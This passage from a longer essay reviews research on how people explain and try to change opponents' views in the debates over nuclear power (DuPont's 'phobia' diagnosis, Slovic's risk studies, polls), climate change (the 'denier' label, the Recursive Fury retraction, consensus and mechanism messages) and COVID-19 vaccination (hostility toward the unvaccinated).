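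Some corrections of political falsehoods last for weeks, according to Nyhan, but people often drift back to their earlier beliefs or to whatever suits their party. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he had been born in the United States, but the share who did was back to its previous level by 2012. Politicians and broadcasters kept repeating the false claim, and a correction heard once can't compete with that. Most people who need a correction never see it. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of those who read a false or misleading article that fact-checkers had examined also read the fact-check.

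Low opinions of opponents seem to last for weeks or months. In the election study, Schwalbe and colleagues repeated their questions after 24 days and found the objectivity illusion almost as large as before. After three months, Hughes and Stewart again questioned 500 of their participants, who still thought that the other party acted out of hatred and their own out of love. Waytz and colleagues measured the effect of their $12 offer in a single session, so the effect may not have lasted as long as the bias it was meant to correct.

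## Nuclear power: public fear treated as a phobia

Most persuasion experiments follow people for minutes or weeks, but the argument over nuclear power has lasted more than fifty years. In the early 1980s, some supporters of nuclear power explained opposition to it as a mental condition. Because they were diagnosing people who feared a technology, the closest parallel in the AI debate is the charge that people who warn of catastrophe are acting out of fear.

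### A psychiatrist watches the news

Robert DuPont, an American psychiatrist who ran a phobia clinic in Maryland, became interested in nuclear power when a journalist asked him to watch old television news. In Frontline's *Dr. Robert DuPont*, an interview for American public television, he recalled watching 13 hours of network reports from the previous 11 years. He said reporters rarely described anything that had happened and instead described what had almost happened or might happen next. DuPont called this "what if" fear and compared it to the fear of lifts or flying. From about 1980 to 1985 he visited power plants, spoke to public groups and wrote about the subject. When the interviewer suggested that nuclear fear was a mass pathology, he agreed.

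*Nuclear fear a phobia* (1984), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, says the US Energy Department agreed to pay DuPont $85,000 to see whether people could overcome their fear of nuclear power. He described the fear as "widespread, irrational, and aggressively exploited" by opponents of nuclear electricity. Years later, he told Frontline that he had no economic stake in nuclear power.

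Other supporters thought the industry had a sales problem. *Marketing Nuclear Energy* (Liles, 1980), a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, recommended seven principles of persuasion from an official who had run Allied psychological warfare in Europe. According to *How to Make Advertising about Nuclear Energy Effective* (Bisconti, 2021), industry leaders decided to pay for a large advertising campaign because of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Ann Bisconti joined the campaign in 1983 to run its research and still polls the public about nuclear power.

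### The case for the diagnosis

A phobia is a fear out of proportion to the danger, so DuPont first had to show that the danger was small. He argued that nuclear plants had an outstanding safety record, and later figures mostly support him. Our World in Data estimates that nuclear power causes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour, roughly the electricity 100,000 American homes use in a year. That figure includes deaths from the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Coal causes about 25, mostly through air pollution. Estimates of Chernobyl's eventual death toll vary widely, but even 50,000 deaths would raise the nuclear figure only to about 0.5.

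DuPont also thought the fear itself did harm. He said it made utilities spend more and more on safety until nuclear electricity became unaffordable, and they built coal plants instead. *Public's Dread of Nuclear Power Limits its Deployment* (Dove, 2019) describes Carnegie Mellon research suggesting that dread may make people want less nuclear power than they otherwise would. Our World in Data attributes about 2,300 deaths to the stress of evacuating the area around Fukushima, and one to radiation. Some evacuation was sensible while nobody knew how much radiation would escape. The Californians DuPont mentioned in NPR's *Fear Dominates Discussions On Nuclear Power* (2011) are harder to defend. They were taking potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine, although the damaged plant was across the Pacific.

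DuPont proposed the same cure he used on nervous flyers. He wanted children to visit nuclear plants, and he wanted utilities to build the plants in the middle of big cities, where people would see them every day. He said facts had "very little to do with" getting over a fear.

But a safety record only partly answers "what if" fear. People feared a rare catastrophe, and a few decades without one couldn't show how rare it was. DuPont praised the industry's "remarkable safety record" in November 1984, less than eighteen months before the Chernobyl accident. American reactors had a different and safer design, but the public had to take experts' word for that.

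### Radiophobia after Chernobyl

The word "radiophobia" is older than nuclear power. A Los Angeles doctor used it in the title of a 1903 paper, and in the 1920s it could mean a fear of radio broadcasts. After Chernobyl, Soviet officials and doctors applied it to people who blamed radiation for their illnesses.

Those who treated public fear of nuclear power as a phobia had a point. In 2005, a review by United Nations agencies and the affected governments called damage to mental health the largest public health problem caused by the Chernobyl accident. DuPont told Frontline that after a frightening event people blame it for all sorts of complaints, including backaches. But Chernobyl also caused thousands of cases of thyroid cancer, mainly in people who had drunk milk containing radioactive iodine as children. Surgery for the cancer leaves a scar across the throat that people call a "Chernobyl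 necklace".

DuPont also said that many Europeans were still avoiding milk because of Chernobyl, and that this made no sense. He was right about most of them, since radioactive iodine loses half its radioactivity every eight days. But for a family living near the plant in May 1986, avoiding fresh milk was one of the best precautions available. Officials who called all such behaviour radiophobia did not help people tell useless precautions from good ones.

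### What people mean by "risky"

In the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues in Oregon began measuring how people judge dangers, using an approach known as the psychometric model of risk. They asked 40 members of the League of Women Voters, 30 students, 25 members of a business club and 15 specialists in risk assessment to rate how risky 30 activities and technologies were. The table shows the ranks of four of the 30, with 1 as the riskiest.

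| Activity or technology | League members | Students | Club members | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The League members and students estimated that nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list. However, they thought a disastrous year could be about a hundred times worse.

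The researchers also had people rate each item from 1 to 7 on nine characteristics. These included whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, whether scientists understand it, how new it is, whether it kills many people at once, and whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread. The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that combines scales that tend to go together, to reduce the nine characteristics to two factors. "Dread risk" covers dangers that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and involuntary. "Unknown risk" covers those that are new, unfamiliar and slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of almost every scale.

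All four groups, including the specialists, gave similar ratings on the nine characteristics but disagreed about how much these should count. The specialists' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each activity causes, while the other groups also gave weight to dread and possible disasters. *The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) describes the same split over radiation. The public worries about nuclear power and nuclear waste but much less about medical X-rays and radon, a natural radioactive gas. Most radiation experts think these priorities should be reversed. Slovic's explanation is that people's acceptance of a risk depends partly on whether they trust those managing it and can see a benefit.

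On this view, someone who skis every winter but opposes a nearby reactor needn't be confused. She chose to ski, can stop when she likes, and mostly endangers herself. Other people decided to build the reactor, and she has to rely on them to run it safely.

This defence has limits. Nobody consents to breathing smoke from a coal plant either, and coal has killed far more people. People who already disliked nuclear power may also have given it bad scores on everything, in which case the ratings would be a result of their opposition as well as a reason for it.

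DuPont's explanation was very similar. He said people fear nuclear power because an accident could kill many at once, someone else controls it, it is unfamiliar, and they don't think they need it. Slovic and DuPont mostly agreed about what bothers people but disagreed about whether it should bother them. Rating scales can't settle that disagreement, because the answer depends partly on how much consent and control are worth compared with lives.

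### Fear, ignorance or distrust?

Daniel Levi and Elaine Holder tested the phobia theory on students living near the Diablo Canyon plant in California. In *Nuclear Power* (1986), they surveyed 210 of these students about anxiety, the environment and energy. Students who cared more about the environment were less willing to accept nuclear plants, and those who believed experts' safety assessments were more willing. In *Psychological Factors in the Nuclear Power Controversy* (1988), they surveyed 289 students and found no difference between supporters and opponents on emotional measures, though opponents were more afraid of safety problems at the plant.

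DuPont could have replied that someone with a phobia of lifts may be calm about everything else. That's true, but anyone who thinks a plant is unsafe will be more afraid of it, with or without good reason. The clearer difference was that supporters had more trust in what government and industry officials told them and in those officials' willingness to protect the public.

The 1988 survey also counts against a more common explanation, that people oppose a technology because they don't know enough about it, so the remedy is to teach them. Critics call this the deficit model. Levi and Holder found that supporters and opponents of nuclear power knew the same number of facts about it.

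A well-known case against the deficit model comes from sheep farms in Cumbria, in north-west England, where rain deposited radioactive caesium from Chernobyl. In June 1986, officials banned the sale of contaminated sheep and said the restrictions would last three weeks, but on some farms they lasted until 2012. Scientists had based their forecast on clay soils, which trap caesium, but the soil on those hills is peaty and lets grass keep absorbing it. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and found that they had lost trust in the scientists for good reasons. The scientists had been too sure of themselves and had ignored what the farmers knew about their own land and animals, so teaching the farmers more physics wouldn't have restored their trust.

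Some evidence still supports the deficit model. In Bisconti's *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (2026), 75% of Americans who felt very well informed about nuclear energy strongly favoured it, compared with 30% of the whole sample. But these respondents may not have been as well informed as they felt, and they may have read more about nuclear energy because they already liked it. Between 2025 and 2026, Americans also came to feel less informed about nuclear energy but more favourable towards it.

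### Fifty years of polls

Opposition to nuclear power grew before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which many people blame for it. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that opinion began to turn during the 1970s. The table compares that early fall in support with more recent American polls from Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* (2025) and *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026), ecoAmerica's *American Climate Perspectives 2025* (2025) and Bisconti's survey.

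| Source | What people said | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times | Would accept a plant in their community | 58% (1971) | 28% (1980) |
| Gallup | Favour using nuclear energy | 57% (1994) | 61% (2025) |
| Gallup | Want more emphasis on nuclear power | 39% (2021) | 46% (2026) |
| ecoAmerica | Support nuclear power | 49% (2018) | 58% (2025) |
| Bisconti | Favour using nuclear energy | About half (1983) | 77% (2026) |

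Bisconti's figure is much higher than the others, perhaps partly because everyone in her online sample chose a side. Her long connection with the nuclear industry is another reason to prefer Gallup's numbers. All three pollsters, however, found that support has risen in recent years.

The rise wasn't steady. Support in Gallup's polls peaked at 62% in 2010, and in 2016 a majority of Americans were opposed for the only time on record. People are also still warier of a plant near home than of nuclear power in general. In 2026, 53% opposed a plant in their area and 45% were in favour, a smaller lead for opposition than the 13 to 29 points in polls from 2001 to 2007. People object to other facilities near home too. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans oppose having an AI data centre nearby.

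Accidents explain some of these changes. *Geospatial Dynamics of Online Attention to Nuclear Power in Japan* (2026) cites polls of nearly 25,000 people in 42 countries, in which acceptance fell overall after Fukushima. In the United States, though, supporters still outnumbered opponents until 2015. The historian Spencer Weart found that nuclear fear declined after 1986, the year of Chernobyl. Physics World's *Nuclear fear revisited* reports that he partly credited better relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, which suggests that some of the fear had been about bombs.

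Gallup connects the 2016 low in support for nuclear power with cheap petrol and the later recovery with inflation. Bisconti's survey fits this explanation, since 44% of those who considered energy a very serious problem strongly favoured nuclear power, compared with 20% of everyone else. But the timing fits less well, because the share of Americans who worried a great deal about energy fell from 47% in 2022 to 35% in 2025, while support for nuclear power rose by six points between 2023 and 2025.

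Concern about climate change has probably helped too. In British studies, more people accepted nuclear power when researchers presented it as a way to limit climate change, but the researchers called this "reluctant acceptance". Among Democrats, who worry more about the climate than Republicans, the share wanting more emphasis on nuclear power rose by 10 points between 2021 and 2026. ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026) found that concerns about health, safety and waste had generally eased since 2018, while cost remained a primary focus.

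Some results support DuPont's belief that familiarity reduces fear. In a 2022 survey, 86% of people living near nuclear plants said they would accept a small new reactor at the site. In 2026, when Bisconti asked the general public about adding one at their nearest plant, 70% said yes. But neighbours may also have jobs at the plant or trust the people who run it, and those most afraid of living there may have moved away.

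### Messages about nuclear power

No study isolates the effect of telling people that their fear of nuclear power is a phobia. Polls can't isolate it either, because prices, accidents and politics were changing at the same time. But researchers have tested other messages.

In her 2026 survey, Bisconti showed people eight favourable statements about nuclear energy. They rated the statements highly, but the share strongly in favour rose only from 30% to 33%. A year earlier, she had asked which clean energy source was the most reliable, then shown people a graph of how much of their maximum output different kinds of power plant produce, in which nuclear came first. Strong support rose from 29% to 44%, and opposition fell from 28% to 15%. If that result is reliable, DuPont was too pessimistic about whether facts can change minds. But the survey had no control group, and people answered the same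 question again moments after seeing what looked like the right answer.

*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) reports a better-controlled test with 1,034 British adults. Half read a persuasive case for a new nuclear plant, based on government documents. The others read a balanced version that gave risks as well as benefits, admitted uncertainty and corrected likely misunderstandings. On a scale from 1 to 7, readers rated the balanced version more trustworthy (4.92 against 4.70, *d* = 0.17) and thought better of its producers (4.63 against 4.35, *d* = 0.20).

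The balanced version had its clearest advantage among people who already disliked nuclear power. They trusted it more than the other version and silently argued against it less. Such silent arguing is one sign of reactance, the resistance people feel when a message seems to threaten their freedom to decide. The two versions made readers about equally angry.

Yet the persuasive version produced more support for building the plant, even though people trusted it less. Kerr and colleagues can't tell whether the persuasive version raised support or the balanced version lowered it, because everyone in the study read one or the other. A government that wants approval for its next reactor still has a reason to choose the persuasive leaflet, unless it cares more about opponents believing what it tells them.

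## Climate change: the word "denier" and the messages that were tested

In the dispute over climate change, the people being diagnosed are mostly those who doubt a danger, whereas supporters of nuclear power diagnosed people who feared one. Nearly all climate scientists agree that human emissions are warming the planet, so experimenters know which way an accurate message should move people, which they don't know with AI.

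### "Denier" and "alarmist"

People who defend the word "denier" say that it describes conduct. *Recursive fury* (Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues, 2013) uses "denial" for the active, public rejection of scientific facts, for instance by making it look as though scientists are still debating a settled question, and "rejection of science" for the attitude of people who may be susceptible to such campaigns. One of its examples of denial is a 1996 Wall Street Journal article that accused the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, of corrupting peer review. Myanna Lahsen traced the charge to the Global Climate Coalition, which lobbied for 60 companies and trade associations, mainly in the energy business.

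Matthew Nisbet, who studies communication, made the best-known case against the word "denier" in the Breakthrough Institute's *Questioning the Wisdom of Denier Discourse*. He argues that it inflames opponents and wastes a chance to connect climate change to values that undecided people already hold. He quotes another researcher, John Besley, who said the person called a denier won't care about the name, so the audience to consider is the onlookers. They may decide whom to support without following the argument, and could easily conclude that the name-callers are ideologues.

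Nisbet also shows how the accusation can spread to people who accept the science. The New York Times columnist Joe Nocera believed that climate change was a serious threat but thought an oil pipeline from Canada would do more good than harm. The blogger Joe Romm called him one of the "climate ignorati" and later accused him of being disingenuous about his belief. Defenders of "denier" reply that the word is descriptive and well established in research. Nisbet suspects this defense is circular, though he admits that the word's origin is hard to trace. He thinks advocates and journalists coined it, like-minded scholars adopted it, and the journalists then cited the scholars. In his own surveys he uses "doubtful" or "dismissive" instead.

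"Alarmist" and "warmist" are the counterparts of "denier", and Nisbet has been called a warmist himself. Candice Howarth and Amelia Sharman, writing in The Conversation, object to all these labels. They argue that the labels describe only the extremes, encourage people to treat an opponent's opinion as fixed, and hide the reasons behind it. People who haven't engaged with the subject have no label, and may decide to stay out of it.

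The dispute is harder to settle because "denier" and "alarmist" each have two meanings. A denier can be someone who publicly says that a thing is false or someone who is *in* denial and can't face it. An alarmist can be someone who raises false alarms or someone who panics. Defenders of "denier" rely on the first meaning, which onlookers can check against what a person has said. The second meaning is a psychological diagnosis, and writers who later applied the word to AI often switched between the two.

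Nisbet argues that labels polarize people, as do Howarth and Sharman. They may well be right, but none of them tested the claim by showing some readers the word "denier" and others a milder one.

### The cost of speaking up

An experiment at the University of Exeter comes closer to testing what happens when someone attacks a person who dismisses climate change. In *Speak up for Change?*, Steentjes (2014) had 71 British students read about a conversation in which Sam made a remark that was either racist or dismissive of climate change. In one version, Alex asked how Sam could even think such a thing and called the comment stupid. In the other, Alex said it was interesting and asked, "What makes you say that?"

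When the subject was climate change, students felt less close to Alex after the harsh reply (4.48 on a scale from 1 to 7) than after the mild one (5.24). They also thought Alex was less warm. The harsh reply had no such effect when Sam's remark was racist, so the students weren't simply objecting to bad manners. Steentjes attributes the difference to social norms. Most people think racism deserves a rebuke, but dismissing climate change still seems to be socially acceptable.

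Students also disagreed less firmly with Sam's remark about climate when the reply was harsh. Their average agreement was 2.47 out of 7, up from 1.20. This result is surprising, it comes from fewer than 20 people per version, and the experiment wasn't mainly designed to test it, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

The evidence for the social cost is stronger. *The norms associated with climate change* (Steentjes, Kurz and colleagues, 2017) reports a second experiment in which how moral people considered each issue accounted for the difference between climate and racism. In the last study of the thesis, confronting someone did encourage onlookers to act on the environment, provided the confronter gave a scientific reason, whereas the harsh reply to Sam gave no reason.

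### "Recursive Fury"

The clearest case of psychologizing opponents in a scientific journal began with a survey of visitors to climate blogs. Stephan Lewandowsky, then a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, and two colleagues reported the results in *NASA Faked the Moon Landing—Therefore, (Climate) Science Is a Hoax*, a paper released in 2012. They found that people who believed in conspiracies, such as a secret plan for world government, were more likely to reject climate science.

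The link was much weaker than the title suggests. The correlation was about 0.20 in both this survey and a later one with a representative American sample, so belief in conspiracies accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in views on climate. Support for unregulated markets was a much better predictor. Ruth Dixon and Jonathan Jones later reanalysed both surveys and argued that the data didn't support the conclusion at all. Lewandowsky and his colleagues published a rejoinder.

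Bloggers who doubted climate science had reacted within weeks. They reanalysed the data, complained to the university, requested emails under freedom-of-information law, and speculated about how the researchers had got their result. One theory was that people who accepted climate science had filled in the survey posing as skeptics.

Lewandowsky and colleagues then studied this reaction in *Recursive fury*, which Frontiers in Psychology published in March 2013. They searched the web daily for posts about the survey and sorted the criticisms by psychological criteria, such as whether critics assumed bad intentions, saw themselves as persecuted, or believed that nothing happened by accident. A table listed the criticisms beside the initials of whoever had first made them, and a key identified five bloggers and commenters, one by pseudonym.

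The researchers called their criteria "exclusively psychological" and counted it as an advantage that they didn't need to rebut anything. A correct criticism could therefore get the same classification as a silly one. For example, the table included the complaint that the survey had kept several responses from the same internet address. Someone would have to look at the data to know whether that was a serious flaw or a trivial one. The researchers classified the complaint as a sign of extreme skepticism and of a conviction that the official account must be wrong.

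The researchers had a reason to look for conspiracy theories. Anyone who rejects a scientific consensus has to explain why so many scientists agree, and a plot is one explanation. Some of the bloggers' theories also expanded to include university executives, a media organisation and the Australian government. The revised paper, published in 2015, added that the first person to raise a criticism wasn't necessarily thinking conspiratorially, because the classification applied to how the blogs collectively developed it. But two of the researchers had also written the original survey, so they were diagnosing their own critics.

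According to Retraction Watch's *Recursive recursiveness* (2015), the journal took the paper off its site in the month it appeared and formally retracted it a year later. Stephen McIntyre, one of the people in the table, confirmed in the comments on Climate Audit's *Lewandowsky's Fury* (2014) that he had complained to the journal of "false and defamatory statements" about him. Documents the website DeSmog obtained show other skeptics also called the work defamatory.

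Frontiers, the journal's publisher, gave different reasons at different times for retracting *Recursive Fury*. Lewandowsky described the private discussions in *Revisiting a Retraction*, on the blog Shaping Tomorrow's World. The public explanations are in *Retraction* (2014), by Frontiers in Psychology; *Retraction of Recursive Fury* (2014), by Zucca and Fenter, two of the publisher's managers; and *Rights of Human Subjects in Scientific Papers* (2014), by Markram, the publisher's editor-in-chief.

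| Date | Where Frontiers gave the reason | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | Call with Lewandowsky, by his account | No academic or ethical grounds to retract, but changes might be needed to avoid a defamation claim |
| August 2013 | Message to Lewandowsky, by his account | The risk under English libel law was too great |
| March 2014 | Retraction notice agreed with the researchers | No academic or ethical problems, but the legal context was "insufficiently clear" |
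| 4 April 2014 | Zucca and Fenter | The paper put identifiable people "within the context of psychopathological characteristics" and didn't protect their rights |
| 11 April 2014 | Markram | The people named had not consented to "a public psychological diagnosis" |

Lewandowsky's side holds that the journal gave in to legal pressure. Elaine McKewon, who had reviewed the paper before publication, wrote in The Conversation that threats of litigation caused the retraction and that the case showed how libel law discourages research. Zucca and Fenter said that Frontiers had received no threats. Lewandowsky answered that at least one person had publicly claimed to have made one. In *Clarifying a revisited retraction*, he also argued that Markram's objection was plainly an ethical one and was inconsistent with a notice that reported no ethical problems.

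Lewandowsky seems to be right about the contradiction. The journal's own expert panel, as quoted by a reader on Retraction Watch, also sided with the researchers on ethics, because most specialists treat blog posts as public data that anyone may study without consent. The panel added that this view wasn't unanimous. But Markram's worry doesn't depend on what the notice said. He asked readers to imagine scientists using machine learning to assign personality traits to people from their public statements and publishing the results with names attached. Someone who writes a blog post has agreed to let strangers criticise it, but not to let them diagnose its author.

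In both accounts, the problem was the decision to name people, which created both the legal risk and the ethical objection. In January 2014 the researchers offered a replacement that paraphrased the bloggers' words so that a search engine could no longer find them. Frontiers rejected it as too similar to the original. In 2015 another journal published an anonymized version, *Recurrent Fury*, by Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues. *Recurrent Fury* calls the blogs A to J and softens some of the harsher terms, changing "nefarious intent" to "questionable motives". It also adds two studies in which people who knew nothing of the dispute rated the blog material and found it conspiratorial. Readers on Retraction Watch pointed out that the anonymity was weak because the original was still easy to find.

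The paper drew about 65,000 page views on the journal's site. Three Frontiers editors resigned in protest at the retraction. The university hosted the paper for over a year and received no legal complaint. Yet much of the argument after March 2013 was about libel, consent and academic freedom. The paper had described the bloggers as seeing themselves as persecuted, and they now had a grievance that the publisher's editor-in-chief endorsed.

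### Telling people what scientists think

Many campaigners prefer to tell people about the scientific consensus, often by saying that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. They think most people underestimate this agreement, and will worry more and want more action once they learn how strong it is.

Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor, doubted that this would work on a politically divided subject. His explanation is *identity-protective cognition*, people's tendency to interpret evidence in ways that keep them in good standing with their group. One voter's opinion has no noticeable effect on the climate, but it can lose that voter friends, so it can make sense for an individual to believe what the neighbours believe. His explanation differs from most diagnoses of deniers because he applied it to both political sides and tested it. In a 2012 study of about 1,500 Americans,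 those who knew the most science and were best with numbers were the most divided over climate change, which is hard to explain if skeptics are merely ignorant.

Kahan argues that people also use their group's position to decide who counts as an expert. In one of his experiments, participants were more likely to accept a scientist as an authority when the scientist agreed with people like them. If so, news of a consensus would not persuade the people it was meant for. Kahan also reanalysed a 2015 American study that campaigners had cited in favour of consensus messages. He found that people who read the message did not differ significantly from a control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action.

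In 2024, Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues published a much larger test with 10,527 people in 27 countries. Reading about the 97% figure made people's estimates of the consensus considerably more accurate (*d* = 0.47), probably in part because they had just seen the number. Belief in climate change rose by 0.06 to 0.10 on the same scale, depending on the question, which is at most half of what counts as a small effect. The effect on worry was 0.05 and could have been zero. Support for public action didn't detectably rise as a direct result. Adding that 88% of climate scientists call climate change a crisis made no difference.

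Kahan was therefore roughly right about the size of the effect on most of what campaigners care about, but his explanation, that people defend their group's position, fits the results less well. If it were correct, right-leaning people and those who distrusted climate scientists should have resisted the messages most. Instead, the messages worked better on them, apparently because they had underestimated the consensus more.

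### Eleven messages in 63 countries

Another 2024 study, led by Madalina Vlasceanu and Kimberly Doell, compared 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The researchers measured belief, support for climate policies, willingness to share information on social media, and willingness to do tedious number-checking, in return for which the researchers paid for trees to be planted.

Different approaches worked best on different measures. Making climate change feel closer to people's own lives raised belief the most, by 2.3%. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised support for policies the most, by 2.6%. Frightening information about the consequences increased sharing by 12.1%. No approach increased the number of trees people planted, and several reduced it. The benefits were largely limited to people who weren't already skeptical.

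These results suggest that fear works very well if success is measured by shares, but that nothing works if it is measured by trees. Someone can also accept all of climate science and still oppose a carbon tax for good reasons, such as its cost or because other countries won't follow. Views on policy can in turn influence whether people accept the science. Nisbet, drawing on Kahan's research, argues that conservatives have more incentive to dispute the science when its messengers tie it to regulation than when they tie it to something like nuclear power.

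### Explaining how warming works

Most Americans can't explain the greenhouse effect. Sunlight warms the ground, the ground gives off heat as infrared radiation, and gases such as carbon dioxide absorb some of that heat and send part of it back down. Rotman, Weber and Perkins (2020), in *Addressing Global Warming Denialism*, thought an explanation like this might overcome political resistance because political parties don't take positions on infrared radiation.

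In the first experiment, 140 people read about the mechanism of global warming, read about its consequences, or read nothing. Those who read about the mechanism scored higher on a ten-question quiz (7.8, against 6.5 and 6.8 for the other two groups). But they believed in global warming no more than the others did, averaging 5.91 out of 7, compared with 5.79 for those who read about consequences and 6.00 for those who read nothing.

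Rotman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the explanation changes belief, because it increased understanding and people whose understanding increased believed more. This was especially true of conservatives. The second step is the weak point, because the researchers could assign people to read an explanation but not to understand it, and people who say a text taught them something may already have been open to it. Participants' belief also started so high that it had little room to rise.

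A second experiment, with 270 students, used videos. Independent coders rated students' own descriptions of the greenhouse effect from 1 to 5. The average rose from 1.98 to 3.18 after a video about the mechanism, and from 1.99 to 2.54 after one about consequences. By the same indirect reasoning, the extra understanding raised belief by about 0.15 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Among conservative students, belief in global warming tended to be slightly lower in those who knew more science in general, as Kahan would predict, but higher in those who understood the greenhouse effect. Rotman and colleagues also report a third experiment in which the effect lasted and influenced donations.

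### Did messages drive Republicans away?

*Boomerangs versus Javelins* (Zhou, 2016) describes an experiment in which every message backfired. In March 2014, 478 Republicans and Republican-leaning independents read one of eight paragraphs or, in the control group, a single sentence asking them to think about climate change. Each paragraph tied the issue to free markets, national security, poverty or natural disasters, was attributed to an invented Republican or Democratic politician, and ended by calling for public action.

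Compared with the control group, people who read these paragraphs were more opposed to government action, less willing to act themselves and more certain of their opinions. The effects were two to three times as large among the roughly one-third who were very interested in politics. A message in which a former Republican congressman praised free markets didn't help either.

The study measured what people wanted done about climate change, not whether they thought the planet was warming. One reader of Zhou's article noticed that the paragraphs were politicians' calls to act rather than information about climate change, and that someone might resent being told to act without becoming more doubtful about the science. Another reader asked why the effect hadn't shown up nationally, where the share of conservatives who said the climate was changing had risen by 19 points in two years, to 47%. A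 third replied that saying the climate is changing doesn't concede much if the person means that it has always changed.

Later researchers mostly found that climate messages did not backfire among Republicans, which fits the broader evidence that backfire effects are rare. Rotman and colleagues looked for a backfire because some earlier research had suggested one, but saw no sign of it in people who read about the consequences of warming. In 2022, Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood published an experiment that questioned Americans four times. News coverage of climate science made beliefs more accurate and increased support for government action immediately afterwards, including among Republicans and people who had rejected human-caused warming. However, the gains faded over time, and articles by skeptical opinion writers could erase them. For a campaigner in Zhou's position, forgetting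 may be a bigger problem than backlash.

Zhou's result could still be correct for the kind of message he tested. His study had roughly 50 people per group, too few to show much about any one paragraph, but the results across the eight groups were in the same direction overall. A politician's appeal for action may work less well with Republicans than a news article about science.

The messenger might matter as well. *The Conservative Case for Climate Change Belief* (Brown, 2020), an undergraduate thesis at Mississippi State University, compared scientists with practitioners, who know the subject from their work instead of from academic study. Each spoke to climate skeptics about immigration, national security or climate science. The practitioners were more likely to persuade skeptics to believe in climate change and to express concern about it, while the topic made no significant difference.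 This is one student's experiment, and concern isn't support for a policy, but it suggests that some skeptics object to the speaker as much as to the message.

None of these experiments compared an attack on motives with a reply to such an attack. An American megastudy of 20 messages about trust in climate scientists includes both, according to its *Questionnaire*. One message, by Andde Indaburu and Remi Trudel, tells readers that some of those most responsible for emissions cast doubt on science because admitting the truth would mean facing their responsibility. Another, by Kylie Fuller, responds to the suspicion that climate scientists are paid to support certain policies by giving the median salary of environmental scientists ($80,060) and noting that scientists work on the US government's National Climate Assessment unpaid. People in the control group read about neckties, baseball or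 types of dance.

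## Vaccines: blame, correction and the clinical interview

People argue about vaccines in public, as they do about nuclear power and the climate, but they also discuss them privately with their doctors. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers measured how vaccinated and unvaccinated people felt about each other at a time when many blamed the other side for deaths or lockdowns. Others have tested approaches in which doctors begin by asking hesitant patients for their reasons.

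### Who disliked whom

*Discriminatory Attitudes Against the Unvaccinated During a Global Pandemic* (Bor, Jørgensen and Petersen, 2022) surveyed 10,740 people in 21 countries. Participants read about invented people whose vaccination status and other characteristics varied at random, and said how unhappy they would be if a close relative married each one. Vaccinated participants were 13 percentage points more unhappy about an unvaccinated partner than a vaccinated one. Their reaction to an immigrant from the Middle East was much weaker, at 5 points. Unvaccinated participants showed no clear preference.

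Vaccinated people also rated unvaccinated people as less trustworthy and less intelligent. In another experiment with 1,448 Americans, vaccinated participants were 28 points less willing to let an unvaccinated person sit next to them on public transport, and 7 points less willing to let that person express political views online without censorship. Fear of infection might explain the first result but not the second, since online speech carries no risk of infection.

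Bor and colleagues think vaccinated people saw unvaccinated people as free-riders, who benefit from a shared effort without contributing. They point out that this often misjudges individuals. Someone may have refused the vaccine because of a medical condition, an earlier infection or bad experiences with health authorities.

Other researchers found the same imbalance. In December 2021, Jungkunz asked 6,100 Germans how much they liked an invented person (*Asymmetric polarization by vaccination status identification during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 2024). Willemsen, Serafini and colleagues measured hatred in two American surveys in 2022, with 646 and 503 participants (*Polarization in the COVID‐19 pandemic*, 2025).

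| Study | Measure | Vaccinated people about the unvaccinated | Unvaccinated people about the vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bor and colleagues | Extra unhappiness about a relative's marriage, in percentage points | 13 | −2 (not clearly different from zero) |
| Jungkunz | Liking, from −50 to +50 | −16.1 | −6.4 |
| Willemsen and colleagues, March 2022 | Hatred, from 0 to 4 | 1.45 | 0.55 |
| Willemsen and colleagues, August 2022 | Hatred, from 0 to 4 | 1.67 | 0.60 |

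The first two studies are experiments that randomly varied the invented person's vaccination status, so they show that learning someone's status changed how participants felt about that person. The German wording may have exaggerated this effect, since it said the unvaccinated person "does not want to get vaccinated". The researchers could not randomize the participants' own vaccination status, so the difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated participants may have other causes. General intolerance is an unlikely one, because both groups in the 21 countries reacted similarly to immigrants.

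The American surveys are only correlational. In the second, unvaccinated people hated the government (1.93) but felt little hatred for vaccinated people. Vaccinated people hated the government almost as much as unvaccinated people did (1.68), and they hated the unvaccinated to about the same degree. The groups differed most clearly in how much they hated each other, although Willemsen and colleagues conclude that each was hostile to a different target.

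Identity seems to matter too. In Germany, vaccinated people who felt no connection with others who were vaccinated rated the unvaccinated person at about −3, while those who felt a very strong connection rated that person at −26. That is about as low as supporters of mainstream parties rated supporters of the far-right AfD. Jungkunz didn't vary how strongly people identified with their vaccination status, so this part of the study is also correlational. Disliking unvaccinated people might strengthen the identity as well as result from it.

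### Does blame make people refuse?

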